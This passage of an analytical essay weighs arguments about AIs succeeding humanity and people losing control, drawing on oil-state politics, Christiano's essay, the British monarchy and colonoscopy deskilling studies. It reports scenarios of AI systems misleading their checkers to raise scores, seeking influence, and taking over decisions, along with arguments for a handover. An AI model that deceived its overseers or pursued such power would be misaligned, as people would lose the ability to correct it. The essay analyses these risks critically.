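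None of this would make succession good, but Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He considers this change one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers, and in his February 2026 talk *The future of AI* he recommended embracing them with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Moravec would keep AIs in an inferior position, but Sutton has cautioned against this, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

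Patel accepted all four steps but did not find the idea of kinship reassuring. The Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He would rather give AIs sound values, such as honesty, much as parents try to teach their children good values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Sutton did agree that change should be voluntary. This demanding condition fits badly with his first argument, because if succession is inevitable, people who refuse it will get it anyway.

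*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gaining momentum and mentions Daniel Faggella as someone who opposes the torment and destruction of humans but is open to digital successors. Faggella hosts an interview series on what would make a successor worthy, including an episode with Sutton called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. A worthy successor has to meet some standard beyond having been made by people, so somebody has to decide which machines qualify, preferably while people can still reject them.

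In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks the best future is one in which humans do not make most of the important decisions. Before AIs take over those decisions, the blogger wants people to have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, that they reason well about ethics and change their minds for good reasons, and that they have already succeeded at smaller tasks, such as running a company. AIs could then receive political rights and, because they would be so numerous, would gradually come to make nearly every decision. Bentham's Bulldog worries about a handover to machines that only maximise profit, which is much closer to what unchecked competition would produce.

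### Life without usefulness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give human life a point if people had used AI wisely and the machines were safe. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose would require human effort. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement no longer takes effort. For example, tiny robots could exercise a person's body overnight, and an AI could edit new skills straight into the brain.

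Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could deal with the loss of jobs if it taught people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. Moravec thought people were already suited to such a life, because hunter-gatherers in a good spot could live for several days on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking.

Deep redundancy is harder to answer. Bostrom argues in part that life could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for some loss of meaning. AI could also set people tasks that demand real effort, which he calls artificial purpose. Mountaineers already do something similar when they climb a peak that has a cable car. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in this position could not do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither works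 out how much pleasure would compensate for how much lost meaning nor defends his theory of meaning against its rivals.

*Deep Utopia* makes a good case that people could lose their role and still live well. It is less relevant to control, because it assumes that the political problems have been solved. John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots*, warns of a "crisis of moral patiency" that could damage civilisation even if the robots were neither malicious nor powerful enough to destroy it. A moral patient is someone to whom things happen, as opposed to an agent, who acts. People who had spent their lives as moral patients might be poor at noticing that they were losing control, and might not mind much.

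### What a comfortable people would lack

People who were comfortable but had no power could complain about a mistake but not correct it. For example, they could not overrule the machines if they stopped making a medicine that a small group relied on, or brought children up to be timid. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that humans are bad at correcting their own mistakes. Nearly every past society practised cruelties that later ones condemned, and AIs that reflected carefully might catch such errors sooner. That answer works for errors the AIs would recognise, but if their values were at fault, they would be using those same values to look for the fault. Tests before the handover would reduce this risk, but people could not insist on another test afterwards.

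People's welfare would also depend on somebody else's goodwill. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses an old conception of freedom, in which anyone living under another's arbitrary power is unfree, even if the master is kind. The paper mentions the argument that there was no reason to free a happy slave, which few people would accept today. Barnett's point about the law is the best reply, since everyone already depends on others not to rob or kill them. AIs might want reliable laws for dealing with one another, and might let those laws keep protecting people rather than weaken them. But human societies have often had reliable laws that gave no standing to animals or to some humans.

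Most people have never had any influence over nuclear weapons, or much over their own governments, so Sutton thinks they should concentrate on their families and personal goals, which they can control far better. People without political influence could still choose whom to marry and what to believe, but they might lose that freedom too. *Who's in Charge?* warns that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering its user if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs. Moravec's companies would also substitute their judgements for people's, but for profit.

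A powerless humanity could no longer choose its own future, such as whether to settle Mars or leave it alone. One reply is that nobody gets the future they choose. Robin Hanson (2000) singled out a passage in which Moravec wrote that, in the long run, "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep improving. Values also drift, and few people today would want to live by those of ancient Egypt. Still, each generation so far has been able to reject some of what its parents decided, which a powerless one could not do.

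Bentham's Bulldog argues that people would probably waste the future if they kept control of it. The author guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would be less than a tenth as good as the best possible world, and that an unguided world, the likely result of human control, would be less than a tenth as good as the compromise. Human control would therefore lose more than 99% of the possible value. These estimates depend on the assumption that there is a best world and that machines could find it. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which people keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of space. Most people would lose very little under this deal, though they would need some way to hold the AIs to it.

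The machines might also feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society in which nobody was conscious or had any welfare that mattered morally. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could lead there if conscious minds turned out to be less productive than unconscious ones. People who survived in comfort would still benefit, but the huge machine economy around them would benefit nobody else. Barnett's appeal to the interests of AIs would then fail, because humanity would have given up its influence to machines that had no interests.

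Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests to him that it does something useful, and machines that perceive and plan may need it too. His argument is reasonable but uncertain, since machines may do the same jobs in another way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping. *Artificial Persons* (2026) offers an answer that does not require consciousness. If an AI identifies its own good with certain goals or values, the paper argues, it would be paternalistic to insist that they cannot be good for it just because it does not feel. Alternatively, an AI's claims on others could rest on its ability to reason and choose for itself, a broadly Kantian view that does not depend on welfare. Neither answer will persuade someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without feelings, since an AI of this kind would not suffer if all its projects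 failed.

### Rising incomes and no influence

Suppose people start with 99% of the world's wealth and AIs with 1%. People's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AIs' by 10%, because AIs are better investors. After a hundred years, people own just under half of everything. After two hundred, they own less than 1%, but they are about 17,000 times richer than at the start. Assume also that land stays affordable and people still hold elections, but the AIs make every decision that matters and people cannot change that. Barnett raised this kind of case in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, objecting that its definition of disempowerment was too vague to pick out a world in which people received less than 1% of income but lived very well.

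| What matters | If the AIs are conscious and live well | If the AIs feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | Good, perhaps far better than today | Good for people, and for nobody else |
| Self-rule | People lose it and the AIs gain it | People lose it, and perhaps nobody gains it |
| Humanity's potential | Depends on whether the AIs count as heirs | A catastrophe if it is permanent |

Someone who counts only welfare would see influence as insurance against the AIs one day ceasing to look after people. If a self-governing humanity has a welfare of 100, a richer but powerless one has 150, and losing the AIs' care would reduce human welfare to zero, then the powerless future has higher expected welfare as long as the chance of that loss is below one in three. Counting the welfare of happy AIs would make an even larger risk acceptable. A preference utilitarian would also consider that many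 people want a say in how the world is run, but the preferences of a vast population of AIs could outweigh theirs.

For someone who values self-rule, the outcome would be bad even if the AIs were certain to be kind forever, because people would still live at the AIs' discretion. An arrangement that people chose and could end might be acceptable, like hiring a lawyer the client can dismiss. A permanent one would be much harder to justify, because the generation that agreed to it would be deciding for everyone born later. But if AIs are persons, self-rule is also a reason not to keep them in Moravec's bondage, so it does not support unlimited human control.

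Someone concerned with humanity's potential would first ask whether people could ever recover their influence. If they could, two comfortable centuries without it would be a temporary interruption. If they could not, the judgement would depend on whom that potential belongs to. Moravec and Sutton would say that it had passed to humanity's descendants, as it always does. Someone who thinks it belongs to human beings would call the outcome an existential catastrophe, even if everyone alive was content.

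## Do rulers look after people they do not need?

People without influence could live in comfort only as long as somebody kept paying for it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would pay for people they did not need, while others expect votes and property to protect people. Nobody can test this directly, because no government has ever managed without people. But some governments have needed their people much less than others, and researchers have studied oil-funded governments for decades.

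### Need, fear and the vote

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) is the classic account of how rulers' needs gave people power over them. War required money and men. Rulers could seize both, but people hid their grain, dodged recruiters and rebelled, so it was often easier to bargain. In exchange for taxes, rulers let parliaments approve spending and gave their subjects courts and legal protections. As armies grew, ordinary men gained more bargaining power. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, the last year of the First World War, for which it had conscripted millions of them.

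Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution. A poor majority can threaten to revolt only now and then, perhaps after a lost war or a bad harvest. The rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise believable, because the majority can then set taxes even when it cannot organise a revolt. On this account, the poor gained the vote because they could threaten revolt, which they could have done even if the rich had not needed them.

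Schools are a harder case for the view that states serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan when they describe mass schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. But her findings fit at least as well with the view that states expanded schooling because they feared their citizens. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, to teach children to respect authority. Duvenaud gives Prussia as an example of a state that educated people to make them better soldiers, but Prussia's 1763 rules for village schools also centred on religion and obedience.

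If machines did all the work, governments would immediately stop needing people as workers. Governments might still fear the people until machines could do the policing too, and voters could still remove a government as long as elections decided who held power. Schools that taught obedience might survive all of these changes, but they would be poor evidence that the government cared about the pupils.

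### What oil does to governments

A rentier state lives mainly on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than on taxing its people's work. The government receives this income directly, and only a few people are needed to produce it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways this could free a government from answering to its people. It can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to ask how it spends them. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, hire more police, or stop businesses and unions from becoming strong enough to oppose it. Oil can also make a country rich without moving its people into the skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power.

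Specialists on the Middle East disagree about how taxes affect politics. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had led to revolts.

Ross tested the general claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0, a complete autocracy, to 10, a full democracy, and measured its fuel exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). He then estimated how strongly those exports predicted the score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, its income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

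A rise in fuel exports worth about 14% of GDP was associated with a fall of half a point in a country's democracy score over five years. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the fall was about 1.5 points. The effect shrank by about 60% when Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula. In his model, the effect was larger in poorer countries. A new oilfield that exported $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000.

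Exporters of food and other farm products showed no such loss. This supports the rentier explanation, because farming employs many people and most of the export money goes to them rather than to the government.

Ross had less success in showing how oil hinders democracy. The estimated effect of oil fell by 17% when he allowed for how much each government relied on taxes, by 7% when he allowed for government spending, and by 6% when he allowed for military spending. Most of the effect remained unexplained, though his measures were crude. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, which is surprising if paying taxes gives people lasting power over their rulers. Ross called these tests suggestive.

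### The argument over the evidence

Oil states differ from other states in ways that statistical controls cannot fully cover. Bad government may discourage industry, leaving oil as most of a country's exports, and may also make the country undemocratic. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

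Haber and Menaldo made that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using records going back to 1800, they tracked how democratic each country was as its income from resources rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as that income grew, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical models covering up to 163 countries also gave no sign that resource income made countries less democratic.

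Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* to reach a different conclusion. They pointed out that a dictatorship with oil can become a little more democratic and still fall behind similar countries without oil, so researchers who follow only the oil states will miss the effect. They also thought most of the two centuries were irrelevant. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and until the 1970s a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or forced better terms on it. By one estimate, this raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

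If oil money in a ruler's hands is what matters, the effect should appear only after that change. Andersen and Ross calculated the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year:

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 of oil per person | More than $500 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

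At the later rates, just over half of the dictatorships in the first column would become democratic within twenty years, compared with about a quarter of those in the second.

Andersen and Ross found the same pattern when they compared each country with itself over time, but its size depended heavily on when they assumed the change had happened. In one model, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They concede that they cannot prove the takeovers caused the change. They estimate that oil explains less than 5% of the changes in democracy scores, even within oil-rich dictatorships.

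Since governments took control of their countries' oil, dictatorships with plenty of it have been slower than others to become democratic. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

Even the narrow claim has an exception in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning which found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich have less to fear from majority rule when oil revenue can pay for what the majority wants, because voters then have less reason to tax the rich. AI revenue could conceivably have the same effect.

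All of these studies measure how a country chooses and restrains its leaders, not whether its people are healthy, educated or well fed. A government could meet all of those needs without giving people any say in who leads them or how.

### Oman and Norway

Oman comes close to being an example of rulers looking after people they do not need. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 38% of its GDP. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil, quotes figures on child deaths in Oman from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In 1971, a year after Sultan Qaboos took power, 159 of every 1,000 children born there died young. By 2010 the figure was nine, while the average for the Middle East was 32. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries where most citizens live in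 abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with these figures.

Omanis gained little control over the government that did this for them. The sultan appoints the ministers, political parties are illegal, and the elected assembly has limited powers.

Oil money alone does not explain Sultan Qaboos's generosity. Equatorial Guinea received about as much per person, roughly $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and has also had one ruler since the 1970s. But the president's circle kept most of the money, and 109 of every 1,000 children there still died young in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers prefer to keep oil revenue for themselves and share it when they are afraid of losing power. Qaboos had good reason to be afraid, because he inherited a war against Marxist rebels in southern Oman.

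The Gulf also provides evidence that rulers do not always look after the people they need. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait, whose economies would stop without them. Yet they can rarely become citizens, and an employer or the police can have a troublesome worker deported. Citizens live far better, although the economy needs their work much less. Both governments depend on foreign workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them, and the workers have no vote and little chance of organising a revolt.

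Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found its first large oilfield in 1969. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, stresses that the country already had an honest civil service, working courts and a press that watched the government. Norway put much of the oil money into a national investment fund, which by early 2025 held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

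People who had to live on AI revenue would be much safer in Norway's position than in Oman's. Norwegians can vote out a government that wastes the oil fund, but Omanis can only hope that the sultan still thinks it wise to be generous. A successor with machines to put down a revolt might have less reason to be.

Norway's government, though, has always needed its people. Only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, and in 1995 fuel exports were 13% of GDP, about a third of Oman's share. Most adults have jobs and pay high taxes. Norway shows that voters who already control a state can keep a windfall, but not that they could do so after losing their jobs.

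Botswana is a closer match in that it has held regular elections since independence in 1966. In 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% of GDP, almost as large a share as oil was in Oman. Ross counts it among the countries that have done relatively well despite such wealth. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and handed over power. So a democracy can survive heavy reliance on a resource that employs few people, although Botswana's government still needed human soldiers and officials.

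### Applying the argument to AI

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI that could do every job would remove it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect that governments living on taxes from AI companies would gain little by investing in people.

Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this would not matter if nobody had a reason to fund the school. They expect the same for any job that depends on public money or ordinary people's spare income.

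In their view, AI would also be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. Its rulers also know that the oil will run out or lose its value, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries that need its people. AI would not run out, and it would keep getting better at the jobs people still did.

Oman is a difficult case for this argument because its ruler had little economic reason to invest in people but did so anyway. Drago and Laine respond that a government that shares its wealth out of fear can go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would give it less to fear. Their second point is stronger, and it shifts the argument from money to force, since a government that doesn't need its people's taxes could still have to worry about a revolt.

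*The Intelligence Curse* uses the Democratic Republic of Congo as its example of failure, which is weaker than its answer on Oman. Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion in the ground, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals earn nothing until somebody digs them up, and decades of war and misrule have made that difficult. One reader objected on LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

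Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 the average OECD government raised about 12% of its revenue from taxes on companies. They say that if governments come to rely on AI companies as much as Norway, Congo or Saudi Arabia relies on its resources, the resource curse is taking hold. But Norway is their best example of a country that escaped it. So a rising share of revenue from companies would show that a government needed its people less, but not that it had begun to neglect them.

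*The Intelligence Curse* proposes developing technology that prevents AI disasters without concentrating control, spreading AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic. AI that made workers more productive would keep governments dependent on them for longer, but only until machines working alone became cheaper. Stronger democratic institutions could still protect people after that.

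### Taxing what the machines produce

*Position* justifies its tax partly by the revenue that governments would lose as wages fell. It cites a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how sharply taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of all income, but less than 10% when they receive a tenth of it, whatever the tax rate on wages.

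The new tax would apply to tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The country where the customer lived would collect the money, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

Collecting the tax would be difficult, because AI companies count the tokens themselves and could under-report them. *Position* proposes that cloud companies, which run the models, check the figures against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on typical use, an approach borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. For now only inspection would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two methods. Companies that ran models on their own computers could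 avoid the tax altogether. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

The tax would apply to final consumers and not to companies that buy AI services from each other, so a government that relied on it would have some interest in people having money to spend. But if that money came from the government, the tax would only take back part of what the government had paid them. The tax might also raise very little in an economy where companies traded mostly with each other.

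### Where the comparison breaks down

Oil states understate the risk from AI in one way, because their rulers still need people to run the oil industry and enforce orders. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the exports that paid for his government. The following February, the army declared itself neutral, and his regime collapsed within hours. If machines had pumped the oil and enforced his orders, workers and soldiers could not have weakened the regime by refusing to do so.

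In another way the comparison is too gloomy. Every society looks after many people whose work it does not need. Governments pay for children partly because children will work one day, but they also pay for the very old and for people too disabled ever to work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most people who cannot work have relatives who love them and would be outraged if the state abandoned them.

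Rulers sometimes fail to protect people they do not need. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom it described in propaganda as a burden on everyone else. Hitler then stopped the gassings. Many historians think he did so partly because relatives and churchmen had protested and he needed public support for the war. Doctors kept killing patients, but less openly, until the war ended. The victims had been safest when people the government needed spoke up for them. Such protests would lose much of their force if a government no longer needed anybody.

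Supporting people might also become very cheap. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) allows that AI could create a world of superabundance with unprecedented human freedom. If keeping everyone in comfort took 1% of a country's income instead of 30%, a ruler with only a little goodwill might do it. But someone would still have to decide to spend the 1%, and land might stay expensive however rich the country became.

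### What would settle the question

Researchers could try to separate the effects of need, fear and votes by studying public spending on people who will never work. If governments act mainly out of need, they should become less generous to these people as they rely less on taxing wages, even where elections stay free. If votes matter more, generosity should instead rise with the number of these people and their relatives who vote, and with how close elections are.

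Bahrain offers a partial test of whether rulers look after their citizens because they fear them. It recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, so its rulers depend less on citizens who might refuse to fire on their neighbours. In 2011 they crushed mass protests with the support of Saudi troops. If rulers with foreign forces cut their citizens' benefits more readily than rulers with local forces, that would strengthen Drago and Laine's warning about automated armies.

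Alaska has tried something like living on a dividend, though most Alaskans also had wages to fall back on. The state pays every resident a yearly sum from its oil fund and has no state income tax. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment to about half of what residents had expected, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but he could not get the legislature to agree.

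The decisive case would be a democracy where AI companies paid most of the taxes, few people had jobs, and the government ran short of money. The government would then have to choose between paying people who could offer it only their votes and buying more machines.

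## Can people steer what they no longer run?

Even if nobody needed their work, voters would still be in control as long as the government they elected could change what the machines did. Davidson thinks people could keep that ability if they had honest AI to advise them. Other writers, the earliest more than a century ago, have argued that people who stop running a system eventually lose the ability to direct it.

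### How dependence could end control

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a cell, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. People still maintain it, but each has mastered only part of the instructions its designers left, and nobody alive understands the whole Machine. When the music starts to sound wrong and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, the Machine stops, and everyone who depends on it dies.

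Forster's people lose control because they no longer understand what they depend on. Nobody has taken power from them. They could still give orders, but they don't know which orders would help. They die because the Machine fails, so the story ends in the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes. A Machine that could repair itself might have kept them alive and helpless indefinitely.

A passage by Theodore Kaczynski describes how people could lose control without any breakdown. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). Joy had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that its author was the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured more than twenty. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought the argument needed an answer.

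Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions worked out better. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make. People could still switch the machines off, but doing so would amount to suicide, so they would have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions".

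Kaczynski treats the choice as all or nothing in this passage, which makes dependence look more final than it usually is. A city cannot do without electricity, but it can close one power station, change supplier or rewrite the rules for the grid. His argument is strongest where the machines are so interdependent that nobody can replace one without stopping the rest. He also considered a future in which a small elite kept control of the machines and everyone else became superfluous, which is close to the outcome Davidson fears most.

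In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained why people might not notice that they were losing control. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it does best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. At first people would notice the difference and correct it with better measures and extra rules. But the systems would keep getting better at raising their scores, sometimes by misleading the people who check them. Human reasoning would gradually become unable to compete, and people would lose any real influence over society's direction.

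Suppose a mayor tells an automated police service to cut crime, and it responds by making crimes harder to report. Victims know what has happened and can complain. If other automated systems summarise the complaints, write the news and advise the mayor, each optimising for its own score, the mayor may never learn of the problem. The police service will still follow any order the mayor gives, but the mayor cannot reliably tell which orders are needed. Christiano's essay also describes systems that seek influence for its own sake, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

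*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to public attention. Governments that respond to whatever is most visible use up their money and experts on one crisis after another, until they have nobody left who can plan ahead or challenge a machine's recommendation. Elections and budgets continue, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. In the paper's own simulation, which illustrates the argument but does not test it, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

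The people Forster describes lack understanding, those Kaczynski describes lack a workable alternative, and those Christiano describes lack reliable information. These problems have different remedies, and a society could solve one and still lose control through another. For instance, engineers who understood the whole power grid couldn't help a mayor who was given false crime figures.

### The British monarchy

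Kulveit's comparison with the British king suggests that a formal role can remain after the power behind it is gone. The king still appoints the prime minister, and no bill becomes law without his assent, but no monarch has refused assent since Queen Anne in 1708. Humanity could likewise end up approving whatever its systems decide.

One objection is that kings lost much of their power through revolt and the threat of revolt, not by letting others do the work. Charles I fought Parliament, lost, and was beheaded in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange invaded and many of James's own officers changed sides. The Bill of Rights then barred the Crown from raising taxes or suspending laws without Parliament's consent. In 1832, with the country close to revolt, William IV reluctantly agreed to create enough new lords to get electoral reform through the House of Lords. The people who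 took power from the Crown had money, weapons and aims of their own. Obedient machines would have no such aims, so these events are poor evidence of what happens to people who delegate to machines.

A power that its holder rarely uses can become almost impossible to use, even if nobody abolishes it, because everyone else has made arrangements that leave it out. George I stopped attending most cabinet meetings in about 1717, and ministers became used to settling policy without him. In 1834 William IV tried to take back some of the monarch's power by dismissing the government. His new prime minister, Robert Peel, could not get a majority in the House of Commons and resigned within months, and the old government returned. The king could still legally dismiss a government, but governing now required the support of the Commons, which he could not secure. No British monarch has dismissed a government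 since.

But the ministers had voters behind them. The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries are a closer parallel. They left much of the work of government, including command of the army, to officials called mayors of the palace. In 751 one of these officials, Pippin, obtained the pope's approval, took the throne and sent the last king of the old dynasty to a monastery. The kings may have been less idle than this suggests, since the best-known accounts of their idleness come from writers loyal to Pippin's family.

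A ruler who does none of the work can also keep some control. King Juan Carlos of Spain had very little political power under the 1978 constitution when armed civil guards stormed parliament in February 1981. He telephoned the regional commanders and appeared on television in uniform to order the army to support the elected government. Nearly all the commanders obeyed, and the coup collapsed the next day. His title gave him control because the commanders accepted his orders. Whether machines would accept human orders would depend on how people had built them and who could alter them.

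The British case shows that formal authority is poor evidence of control and that unused authority can lapse, but not that authority must lapse whenever someone else does the work.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A king can command an army without knowing anything about tanks, but someone who oversees a machine's work may need enough skill to tell when it is wrong. The best-known evidence that people lose such skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

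*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI near the end of 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience, worked in both periods.

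Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the assisted doctors did no better than they had without help a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in trials where AI appeared to improve detection, the doctors working without it may already have become worse at unaided detection from using it.

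The fall may have involved mainly the less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the overall result and thought over-reliance on AI partly explained it. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not measure how attentive the doctors were.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres' workload did change, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the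 doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

One centre also accounts for much of the result. Its rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that large falls at the centres with the highest starting rates could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Without that centre, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance, based on a simple statistical test.

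Later work has not confirmed the finding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then tested for this effect at three Norwegian clinics. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

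| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a drop as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller drop.

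Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were working with AI on other days of the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The studies also used different measures, so if doctors who are used to AI overlook mainly the smallest growths, this could show up in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

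Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring. But ordinary practice over those three years could have improved the doctors' skill and hidden a loss caused by AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI tools for detecting bowel cancer early, fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

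Even if the Polish figures are exactly right, the doctors kept about four-fifths of their detection rate and could have gone on working without the machine, though patients would have been worse off. Some of the people who control a hospital's AI don't need the skill it replaces. Hospital managers cannot do colonoscopies, but they can replace a system that performs badly, as long as someone independent counts how many patients later develop cancer. If the same company supplied both the AI and the count, the managers would be in the position of Christiano's mayor.

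### A model of growing reliance

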